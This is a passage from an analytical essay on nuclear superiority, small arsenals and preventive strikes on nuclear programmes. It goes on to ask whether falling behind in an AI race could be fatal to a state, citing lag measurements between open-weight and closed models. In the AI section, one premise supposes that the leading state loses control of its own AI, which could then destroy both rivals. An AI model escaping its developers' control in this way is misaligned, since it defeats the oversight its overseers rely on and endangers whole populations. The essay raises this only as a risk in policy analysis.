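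In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book, Sechser and Fuhrmann reported that this remained true even when the nuclear-armed state had more weapons than its opponent.

Part of the disagreement is about how to count the crises. Kroenig reached 52 observations by dividing the 20 crises into pairs of states and entering each pair twice, so the Cuban missile crisis appears once as an American victory and once as a Soviet defeat. Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that this adds no new information. When they counted each of the 20 crises as a single event, they found that the superior and inferior sides had won at similar rates. They also found coding errors, but correcting them only weakened Kroenig's main result and did not eliminate it.

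How alliances are counted makes a bigger difference. In the Berlin crisis of 1961 the Soviet Union prevailed over the United States, which had far more nuclear weapons. That should count against Kroenig's theory, but he also compares the Soviet Union separately with Britain and France, both of which had smaller arsenals, so the same crisis adds four observations in the theory's favour. Once Sechser and Fuhrmann counted American weapons on the side of America's allies, the effect of superiority disappeared.

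Some of the cases in Kroenig's data have little to do with coercion. In 1964 the United States flew Belgian paratroopers into Congo to rescue hostages from Soviet-supported rebels. Moscow denounced the operation, and the data record an American victory over the Soviet Union, although Washington had demanded nothing from the Soviets.

In a blog exchange about the two articles, Kroenig (2013) pointed out that in 10 of the 29 statistical models in Sechser and Fuhrmann's appendix, having nuclear weapons made a state's threats significantly less likely to succeed. He called such results bizarre and blamed the dataset. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that weak states often have good reasons to resist threats from stronger states, including their reputation, and that data should be judged by how researchers collected them. The dataset could still miss some of the benefits of superiority, since a state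 whose advantage is obvious may get what it wants without making an explicit threat.

Later work has not settled the matter. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that the survivability of a state's arsenal seemed to matter more than its relative size. The sufficiency claim would predict this, but they warned against drawing strong conclusions from so small a sample. Another team re-examined the data on threats and concluded instead that the nuclear balance is fundamental to who can compel whom, as they explained in Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence*. Nearly a decade after the original articles, Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, still described the statistical results as conflicting. One reason may be that crises work in different ways, so the answer depends on which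 ones a researcher includes, as *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests.

Individual cases do not show a consistent advantage either. Contributors to an H-Diplo roundtable on Kroenig's later book noted that India held back in the Kargil crisis of 1999 despite its nuclear superiority over Pakistan, and that China took risks against a vastly superior Soviet Union in 1969. The United States got most of what it wanted over Cuba in 1962, when it had many times more strategic warheads than the Soviet Union, but it also had overwhelming conventional forces in the Caribbean. Twenty years later, six of Kennedy's advisers, including McNamara and Bundy, wrote that the crisis had shown how little nuclear superiority mattered.

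The question still matters for policy because some American strategists want nuclear superiority to make China and Russia back down. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, reject the historical case for this strategy. *Threading the Needle* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that superiority plays a limited part in crises and that nuclear powers rarely get the chance to coerce each other with conventional forces.

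A large and reliable advantage would probably have been easier to find, though a small one could exist without showing up in 20 crises. But even Kroenig's theory is about which state gives way in a dispute when both can retaliate. If he is right, countries in second place lost some bargaining power, but that does not imply that any of them lost their independence.

### Would Britain and France have been safe without the United States?

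The alliance that complicates Kroenig's data also weakens the British and French cases as evidence for small arsenals. From 1949 the United States had a treaty obligation to defend both countries. American troops were stationed in West Germany, so a Soviet army marching on Paris would probably have had to fight them first. West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had the same guarantee but no nuclear weapons of their own, and the Soviet Union did not attack them either, so it is difficult to say what the British and French arsenals added.

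Defenders of the British and French arsenals reasonably replied that the American guarantee might fail. An American president might not risk New York to save Paris, but a Soviet planner who hoped for this would still have had to worry about decisions in London and Paris. NATO accepted a version of this argument in 1974, when its members declared that the British and French forces contributed to the alliance's overall deterrent. This makes a small arsenal a useful supplement to a large ally. The Soviet Union never tested the guarantee, so nobody found out whether a small arsenal would have been enough alone.

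China looks like better evidence because it had no such protection after breaking with Moscow around 1960, but the timing complicates the case. By Wu's account, American and Soviet officials did not believe that China could retaliate until the mid-1970s, and by then China was no longer so isolated. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, describes how Mao sought better relations with the United States after the border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969. China was therefore most isolated when its deterrent was weakest, and its vast territory, large population and huge army probably protected it then as much as its few bombs did.

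In the following years, China built a modest nuclear force to deter the Soviet Union. Once the force could strike back at Soviet cities, Chinese leaders judged it sufficient, stopped expanding it, and stopped producing material for more warheads. It could do almost nothing to the United States, but by then the United States was close to being an ally, and the two countries had good relations for much of the late Cold War.

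A cleaner test would be a small nuclear power that has no strong ally and faces a hostile superpower. China has arguably been in that position since about 2011, when, according to Zhang, its leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary. Nobody has attacked China, but its leaders did not think their existing force was good enough.

### Why are small arsenals growing?

China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. It now has about 620. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, gives these estimates for January 2026:

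| Country | Usable warheads | Of which deployed | Announced or projected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | |
| China | 620 | 34 | More than 1,000 by 2030 (US projection) |
| France | 290 | 280 | Increase announced in March 2026 |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | Ceiling raised from 225 to 260 in 2021 |

Of the three smaller powers, only China is known to have enlarged its arsenal so far. The estimate of its size is uncertain. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) could match the Pentagon's figure of just over 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to new missile silos. Growth has also slowed. SIPRI's estimate rose by only 20 during 2025, and China would have to add about 75 to 95 a year to pass 1,000 by 2030. American forecasts have been too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China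 might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, roughly four times the Pentagon's count in 2020.

Even so, the change is large. Since 2020 China has built about 320 silos for solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles. Zhang argues that China still aims for a reliable ability to strike back but now faces a different adversary. On this reading, Chinese leaders decided the size of the new force during the military reforms of 2015–16, mainly because they feared American counterforce weapons and missile defences.

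A rough calculation shows why they might have worried. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, meant to stop a small number of long-range missiles. If 40 Chinese warheads could reach the United States and a first strike destroyed 90 per cent of them, four would be left, and the defenders could fire 11 interceptors at each. With 400 such warheads, the same strike would leave 40, and the defenders would have about one interceptor for each. The silos would also make a first strike harder. An attacker that assigned two warheads to each of 320 silos would use 640, more than a third of the warheads the United States has deployed, and might have to aim at empty silos if it could not tell which ones held missiles.

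Precision weapons add to the problem because an attacker might be able to destroy some launchers with accurate conventional missiles instead of nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, suggest that every nuclear-armed state's most important motive for modernizing may be to keep a secure second-strike capability as its adversaries improve their forces.

Some American officials think China instead wants parity with the United States, or the means to coerce its neighbours or to fight a limited nuclear war. The evidence for parity is poor. Even the Pentagon's highest projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, is less than half the present American stockpile. China also appears to have put fewer warheads on its missiles than it could have, which would be odd if it were trying to catch up quickly.

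The case for leverage is somewhat better. The Pentagon believes that China is probably developing weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, and that its accurate regional missiles would be well suited to carrying them. A country that wanted only to threaten cities in retaliation would have little use for such weapons. Chinese doctrine also gives nuclear forces a role in "strategic counterbalance". Kristensen and colleagues read this as a sign that China wants to offset American military advantages and may think nuclear weapons affect its standing among the great powers.

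Survivability explains the silos and mobile missiles well, and a desire for leverage or status may explain some of the rest. China's statements do not help much, because it promises to keep its forces at the minimum that national security requires but has never said how large that is. Kristensen and colleagues think that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because China hides so many launchers in mountain tunnels. If they are right, China's leaders now want more certainty than Mao or Deng did, and more than an outside analyst would say they need.

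France has different reasons for expanding its arsenal. On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that it would increase its number of warheads, and introduced a policy of "forward deterrence" that gives French weapons a larger role in defending Europe. China Military Online's *How will France's nuclear expansion reshape Europe's security landscape?* (2026) links the change to the war in Ukraine and doubts about American commitments, and contrasts it with strict sufficiency. Marcuz (2026), in *How France's new nuclear doctrine strengthens NATO*, sees it as complementing American protection rather than replacing it. France also plans two more squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft by 2035. The expansion may be difficult, and Cartier (2026), in *Les cocottes de Valduc peuvent-elles fournir suffisamment de matières*, asks whether France's weapons complex can supply enough material.

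Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads in 2021 and stopped publishing the stockpile's size, so outsiders may not be able to tell when it grows. In 2025 it announced that it would buy 12 American aircraft able to carry nuclear bombs, to join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement.

None of this is an attempt to match Russia or the United States, but it suggests that the number of weapons a country needs can change. The minimum rises when a rival gets better at destroying or intercepting the country's weapons, and rises further if the country also wants to protect its allies. A small power can stay secure in second place only if it can afford to keep up with those changes.

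### What a small arsenal did not buy

The record supports a fairly narrow version of the sufficiency claim. A small force that could survive an attack made conquest extremely risky, and no nuclear-armed state has lost its independence to an invader. For the reasons above, it is uncertain how much of this is because of the weapons, but nothing suggests that Britain, France or China would have been much safer from invasion with 10,000 warheads.

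These countries were protected from conquest, but other states could still put pressure on them. Britain already had atomic bombs in November 1956, when it abandoned its invasion of Egypt after the United States refused to support the pound. In 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, apparently without much fear of a nuclear reply. China's growing arsenal has not stopped the United States from restricting its access to advanced computer chips since 2022. In each case a nuclear threat would have been so far out of proportion to the dispute that the other side could ignore the possibility of one.

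Small arsenals were also a weak basis for alliances. West Germany relied on the United States throughout the Cold War, although France was next door and had its own bomb. A promise to risk destruction for another country is hard to believe, but the United States backed its promise with hundreds of thousands of soldiers in Europe and a much larger arsenal. France is now trying to offer its neighbours more protection, and has decided that it needs more warheads to do so.

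Nuclear weapons also did not compensate for falling behind in other ways. The Soviet Union had reached nuclear parity with the United States and still had tens of thousands of warheads in 1991. But its economy was failing, its allies in eastern Europe had already left, and by the end of that year the country had broken up without anyone attacking it.

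## When were late nuclear powers in danger of being attacked first?

American intelligence had photographs of a Chinese nuclear plant by 1959, five years before China's first test. Until the mid-1970s, neither superpower thought China could retaliate. For about fifteen years, China's nuclear programme was visible enough to alarm both superpowers but too weak to protect the country, and both considered attacking it. Second place became safe only after this period, and some states never reached that point.

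An attack of this kind is preventive, meaning that a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. A pre-emptive attack is one that a state makes because it thinks it is about to be attacked.

### The commitment problem

War harms both sides, so two states that can foresee its likely outcome should both prefer a bargain that reflects that outcome. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained why they may still fight when one of them is growing stronger. The rising state faces a commitment problem. It cannot credibly promise not to exploit its new power later, because no court or police force can enforce the promise.

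The following example adapts one by Slantchev, in *Rationalist Theories of War*. Two states dispute a territory that yields 100 this year and 100 next year. The leader has a 75 per cent chance of winning a war now. The follower is about to acquire nuclear weapons, after which the leader's chance will fall to one in three. War costs each side 5, and the winner keeps all the income from then on. If the leader fights now, it can expect

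0.75 × 200 − 5 = 145

If it waits, the follower can offer it all of this year's income. Next year, however, the follower could expect 61.7 from a war (two-thirds of 100, minus 5), so it will not settle for less in peace. That leaves the leader at most 38.3 next year, and its best peaceful outcome is

100 + 38.3 = 138.3

The leader therefore attacks, although both sides could do better. From a war this year, the leader can expect 145 and the follower 45. If the leader instead took 100 this year and 50 next year, it would have 150 and the follower would have 50. But both know that next year the follower will be strong enough to insist on 61.7. The follower cannot make up the difference in advance, because it is already offering everything it has this year.

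The leader in this example fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the follower is stronger, as Fearon stresses. It does not expect the follower to attack, so even a sincere promise by the follower never to start a war would not remove the leader's reason to attack.

### Costs, speed and doubt

Small changes to the example can produce peace. With these odds, the leader attacks only if the two sides' combined costs are less than about 16.7, a sixth of one year's income.

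| Cost of war to each side | Leader's gain from fighting now | Leader's best peaceful outcome | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 145 | 138.3 | Attack |
| 10 | 140 | 143.3 | Peace |
| 40 | 110 | 173.3 | Peace |

The more harm a war would do, the less attractive it is to the leader now, and the more the follower is willing to concede next year to avoid one.

The speed of the change matters too. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. If the leader's chance of winning fell only to 60 per cent next year, it could get 165 from peace and would have no reason to attack. States can adjust to gradual economic growth by revising their bargains, but a first nuclear weapon may change the balance much more abruptly. Powell found the same mechanism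 in pre-emptive war, since a state that gives up a large first-strike advantage hands it to its rival.

A leader that is unsure how large the shift will be usually does better to wait. Suppose the follower's weapons programme might fail, and the leader will find out next year whether it has. If it fails, the leader keeps its 75 per cent chance of winning and can get up to 80 in peace. With war costing each side 5, the leader should attack this year only if it thinks the programme has more than an 84 per cent chance of success.

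Doubt about whether a programme exists can have the opposite effect, as Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014). A follower would not start building a weapon if it expected its rival to notice and attack, but it may take the risk if it might escape notice. The leader then has to act on suspicion, and may attack a state that has no programme. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

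### The American lead over the Soviet Union

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949. Shortly before the test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so American leaders had less time to consider a preventive war than they believed.

The debate became more serious after the American monopoly ended, because the United States still had a large lead that it expected to lose. The historian Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) found more official interest in preventive war during this period than earlier accounts had suggested. In 1950 the air force suspended the head of its Air War College, Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. In 1953, his first year as president, Dwight Eisenhower wrote privately that an endless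 arms race might force the country to consider whether its duty to future generations was to start a war at the best available moment.

No American president chose preventive war against the Soviet Union. NSC 68, the main American strategy paper of 1950, rejected the idea partly on moral grounds and partly because atomic attacks alone were unlikely to make the Soviet Union surrender, and its army could still have overrun most of Europe and Asia. By early 1955 Eisenhower's administration had formally ruled out preventive war. In terms of the example, American officials expected a large shift in power, but they also expected the war to be extremely costly and were not sure it would settle anything.

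### Planning an attack on China

China was a much weaker target, and American officials went further in planning an attack on it. The fullest account, Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), draws on declassified documents. These show McGeorge Bundy leading the effort on Kennedy's behalf, though he later described the discussions as talk rather than serious planning.

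Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be intolerable, but officials mainly feared its political effects rather than its use. A State Department report in 1961 predicted that a test would make communism look like the wave of the future and encourage China's neighbours to loosen their ties with Washington. In Fearon's account, the loss is likewise a worse peace rather than a later attack. China's eventual promise never to use nuclear weapons first could have done little to prevent that kind of loss.

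Kennedy first hoped for Soviet help against China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 Averell Harriman, in Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban, had instructions to ask whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and replied that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, since countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest.

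Without the Soviet Union, the options looked worse. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had reported in April on measures ranging from propaganda to a tactical nuclear strike, and warned that unilateral force could lead to retaliation and escalation. In December they completed a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead. Taiwan's security chief, Chiang Ching-kuo, proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as the nuclear plant at Baotou without being shot down.

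American intelligence was also poor. Analysts had mistaken a fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor and assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, but it used highly enriched uranium. A raid based on this intelligence might have done great damage without stopping the test.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the best arguments against an attack. In October 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the real balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China without China being able to strike back. One White House official immediately saw that this weakened the case for attacking. In an April 1964 study of a possible attack, Johnson argued that the United States might not know all the targets and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Even a successful raid would probably delay China's programme by only four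 or five years. China would then rebuild, perhaps underground and with better air defences.

Applying the two-year example to nuclear programmes has a weakness. In the example, war settles the dispute permanently, whereas an air raid on a factory only postpones the shift in power. The attacker goes to war for a few years of delay and may then face the same decision again. President Lyndon Johnson, who was also running for election and did not want a confrontation, let China's first nuclear test go ahead on 16 October 1964.

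China was still in danger of attack in 1969. That March, Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. In September a journalist with ties to Soviet intelligence wrote in a London newspaper that such an attack was possible. The American government, which had once wanted Soviet help against China's nuclear programme, now said publicly that it would be deeply concerned by a major war between the two countries.

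Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts 1969 among the cases in which a state seriously considered a strike, in this instance a Soviet strike on China. Moscow may also have been trying to frighten China into border talks, which opened in October. The Soviet threats came two years after China had tested a hydrogen bomb, so testing a weapon was not enough to end the danger of being attacked first.

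### Iraq, Syria and Iran

Fuhrmann lists several other attacks that governments considered and did not carry out:

| Target | Would-be attacker | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Egypt | 1967 | Egypt had plans to destroy the Dimona reactor |
| South Africa | Soviet Union | 1970s | Moscow asked for American help and did not get it |
| Pakistan | India | 1982–87 | Indira Gandhi approved a raid, then called it off |
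| India | Pakistan | 1984 | Pakistani officials considered striking nuclear sites |
| North Korea | United States | 1994 | A diplomatic agreement ended the crisis for a time |

Israel carried out attacks on Iraq and Syria. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. It was officially a civilian reactor under international safeguards, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would have used it to make several bombs, and that another Holocaust would have followed. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

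The raid on Iraq's reactor had mixed results. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards, but according to an analysis published by the Belfer Center, the raid also provoked a far more focused and determined effort to build a bomb. Iraq was on the verge of success when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991. Nobody can know how quickly Iraq would have moved if the reactor had survived.

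In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb it. He thought that the strike would be easy but that attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause a severe backlash. But few governments complained about Israel's attack, and Syria bulldozed what was left of the reactor.

Iran was a harder target, with several large sites, one of them deep under a mountain. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, thought an attack less likely than press coverage implied, because Iran had spread out its programme, might have had secret sites, and had never fought a direct war with Israel. That changed in 2024, when the two countries exchanged missile and air strikes. Israel also badly damaged Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah, which reduced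 the losses Israel could expect from a larger attack.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, saying it had to stop the country from getting a nuclear weapon, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a bomb, although it had enriched uranium close to the level needed for one. The attackers were therefore acting on what Iran might soon be able to do. Iran reported more than a thousand deaths in the twelve-day war.

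President Trump said that the strikes had obliterated the sites. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. International inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. The 2025 strikes had evidently not settled the matter, and Robert Johnson had expected that an attack on China would not settle it there either.

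### When do states attack nuclear programmes?

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. This was more likely when the two countries had already been in violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic, or when their foreign policies diverged. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation seemed to make little difference. A later reproduction, recorded by FORRT under the same title, used the original data and code and obtained the same estimate for violent conflict. This confirms the calculation but does not test how Fuhrmann and Kreps chose and coded the cases.

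The finding about retaliation is surprising, because the risks of attacking come up repeatedly in the historical records. The Joint Chiefs worried about them in 1963, and Fuhrmann cites them to explain American restraint towards China and North Korea. He also reports that Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Pakistan. One possible explanation is that the dataset includes plans as well as attacks. A government may decide whether to draw up a plan based on the threat it faces, then weigh the risks when deciding whether to carry it out.

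Regime type may not fully explain the finding about autocracies. All the non-nuclear countries whose facilities were attacked were undemocratic, while Britain, France and India built their weapons without being struck. But Britain and France were American allies, which protected their programmes from the Soviet Union and gave the United States no reason to attack them. Their alliances may have mattered as much as their being democracies. Most of the attacks also happened during existing wars, including Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and Iraqi raids on Iran's unfinished Bushehr power station. As of 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes, on Osiraq and al Kibar.

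### Why weaker states were struck

The states that came under attack were usually much weaker than their attackers. Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, argued that we should expect this from the commitment problem. An attacker loses less in a war against a weak country, so a smaller shift in power is enough to make an attack worthwhile. The result of such a war is also easier to predict, which matters to leaders who dislike risk. When two states are nearly equal, the stronger one would suffer more in a war and might lose it, so it will tolerate a larger shift before it attacks.

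An earlier version of Schub's study examined 113 cases in which a state faced a rival with a nuclear programme. Moving from a nearly equal pair, Egypt and Iraq, to a very unequal one, the United States and Iraq, raised the estimated chance of preventive conflict by 21 percentage points, from a baseline of 16 per cent. Few of these cases ended in an attack, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the effect.

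The Soviet Union and China had huge armies and could have turned a raid into a long war, the Soviet Union by invading western Europe and China by attacking Taiwan or American bases. Their size also made it harder to find and destroy every important target. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one essential reactor within reach of Israeli aircraft, and neither could do much to Israel in return. Great powers that already have nuclear weapons are even more dangerous to attack, which is one reason Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the United States or China would go to war over the other's AI programme.

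North Korea shows that a country does not have to be a great power to get through the interval before it has nuclear weapons. In 1994 William Perry, the American defence secretary, thought its nuclear programme was dangerous enough to justify risking war. But North Korea had a large army and thousands of artillery pieces near the border, many within range of Seoul, so even a successful raid could have led to enormous losses in South Korea. These conventional forces made an attack dangerous until North Korea had nuclear weapons, which it first tested in 2006. Iran relied on missiles and allied militias for the same purpose, but by June 2025 Israel had weakened Iran's allies and air defences, and Iran did not yet have a bomb.

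## What would have to be true for falling behind in AI to be fatal?

China was largely out of danger once it had a few dozen mobile missiles. Many people who write about advanced AI expect that a country in second place would never reach a similar point of safety. They think the leader's advantage would grow until the follower could stay independent only if the leader allowed it.

### The argument for dominance

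The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), he counted a lead as a decisive strategic advantage only if it was large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom thought one project was likely to gain such a lead if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in less time than usually separates competing projects. If two projects were six months apart, the leader would finish a one-month jump before the follower started, but both would go through most of a ten-year jump at the same time.

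The jump could be that fast if there were an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Counting only speed and numbers, that equals a million researchers working around the clock. Experiments would still need time and computing power, so AI development would speed up less than a millionfold, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

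The leader would then have to turn better AI into power over other states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors think it would speed up work on every future weapon. It might design missile defences that protected its owner's cities, which Brodie's extra bombs did not do, or sensors that found the other side's submarines.

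Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. It might, for example, have a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's power grid and other infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also escape nuclear retaliation, and its rivals' fate would depend on what it wanted. They compare the rivals to the Aztecs facing the Spanish conquistadors, and think the leader's advantage might last for years or indefinitely. They do not advise any state to seek this advantage, because they expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

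In the strongest version of the argument, even a lead of a few months could be decisive if progress then became fast enough. The leader could stop the follower from ever building an equivalent system.

### What the argument needs

A state that falls behind loses its independence in this way only if all of the following are true:

1. The lead grows, or at least becomes very large.
2. The leader turns the lead into usable power before the follower can react.
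3. That power cancels the follower's ability to retaliate, or gets around it.
4. The leader keeps control of its own AI.
5. The leader chooses to use its advantage against the follower's survival.

If these five conditions were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about 17 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be 59 per cent. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and the conditions are certainly not independent. An intelligence explosion would make the first three more likely to be true together, and would probably make it harder for the leader to keep control. Few governments would accept even a 17 per cent chance of losing their country.

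The fourth premise is also the only one that could be false without making the follower safer. The follower is safer if the lead stays small, if the leader cannot use it in time, if retaliation still works, or if the leader holds back. But if the leader loses control of an AI that can defeat a great power, the leader and the follower may both be destroyed.

### Would the lead grow?

Military advantage is relative, so a large improvement in the leader's AI matters less if the follower makes the same improvement soon afterwards. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give its first developer a "decisive military advantage" only if it produced an extremely rapid or sudden leap in military capability and also undermined existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation. If military capability rose gradually, other states could build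 their own systems and stay roughly level.

A leader might also pull away slowly, through modest gains that add up. Katzke and Futerman think this is less likely, because the follower would see where the race was heading and could steal the leader's work or interfere with it long before it ended. Gradual gains also tend to spread across borders, and a state can stay competitive by using a technology well even if it did not invent it.

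Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single step in AI would be decisive. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. The dominance argument seems to assume that at some level N, an AI can overwhelm anyone whose AI is at level N − 1. Overwhelming a rival may take a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15, and they give several reasons why such a gap would be hard to open.

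Pushing the frontier forward may cost more than catching up with it, because adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns. Followers can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, often through ordinary paid access, which is called distillation, or they can steal the better model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a theft that the best-resourced states had made their highest priority. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three.

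A thief, however, gets only the model the leader had on the day of the theft, and still needs chips to run it and skilled people to improve it. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If both countries had the same model and used all their chips to run it, the United States could run about seven copies for every Chinese one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend on the number of its chips as well as the quality of its AI. On that view, a follower could match the leader's best model and still be far behind.

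The leader could also make copying harder by keeping its best model for itself, which would end distillation through paid access, and by using that model to improve its security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AI might help companies protect their models from theft. They also accept that AI might find more efficient ways to train its successors, and that these gains might not run into diminishing returns. Their case is strongest for the present, when companies sell access to very good models to almost anyone.

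American companies and government agencies have accused Chinese developers of relying on distillation. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (roughly, "After two quiet months, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face for Chinese models?"), offers a counterexample. The Chinese company Moonshot improved its Kimi model in October 2026, after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Moonshot credits the previous version's progress to its own design work. One release is weak evidence, since a developer could have collected the outputs it needed before the defences improved. But if Chinese developers can keep up without distillation, American companies will find it harder to widen their lead by restricting access to their models.

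### How far behind are followers now?

Most public measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. In late 2026 the best open-weight model was Chinese and the best closed models were American, so the comparison roughly indicates how far behind China is.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so some of the lag reflects the difference between open and closed models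 rather than between China and the United States.

The research group Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index, which combines many tests. Cybersecurity is closer to military power. Britain's AI Security Institute measures how far open-weight models are behind in that field in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry does the same for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

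| Measurement | Subject | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months (7 index points) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months (8 index points) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 3 months |

None of this shows that the lead, measured in time, is growing steadily. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. The lag also depends on when one measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 only because 29 days passed after its release. In October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had scored 55 on another index, behind only one closed model, which scored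 58. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2, and the best closed models moved ahead again.

The cybersecurity results are harder to interpret. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks without help. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the networks, though AISI considers the network result weaker evidence. AISI had earlier found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July 2026. But two closed models had made some of the largest jumps in AISI's records in April 2026, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match them. Barry's figure for a later version of GLM is near the top of AISI's range, but the two groups use different tests,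 so it does not show that the gap has widened again.

Public tests may also make followers look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to a test they can see, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on tests with public data, but by 8 to 10 months on tests with private data.

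More seriously, all these figures describe models the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader keeps its best model private for four months and the follower keeps its own private for one, a public lag of three months is a real lag of six. A secret government project would not appear in the figures. The figures could also overstate the lag, since China may have better models than the ones its companies release.

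No American AI company has stayed far ahead of the others for long. *The Epoch Brief* reported in October that Google's best model had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, while one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI shared first place (Mantell and Stewart 2026). This supports the view that leads in AI are hard to keep, but these companies recruit from the same pool of engineers and can buy the same chips, while Chinese companies have less access to both.

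### Three months behind at what speed?

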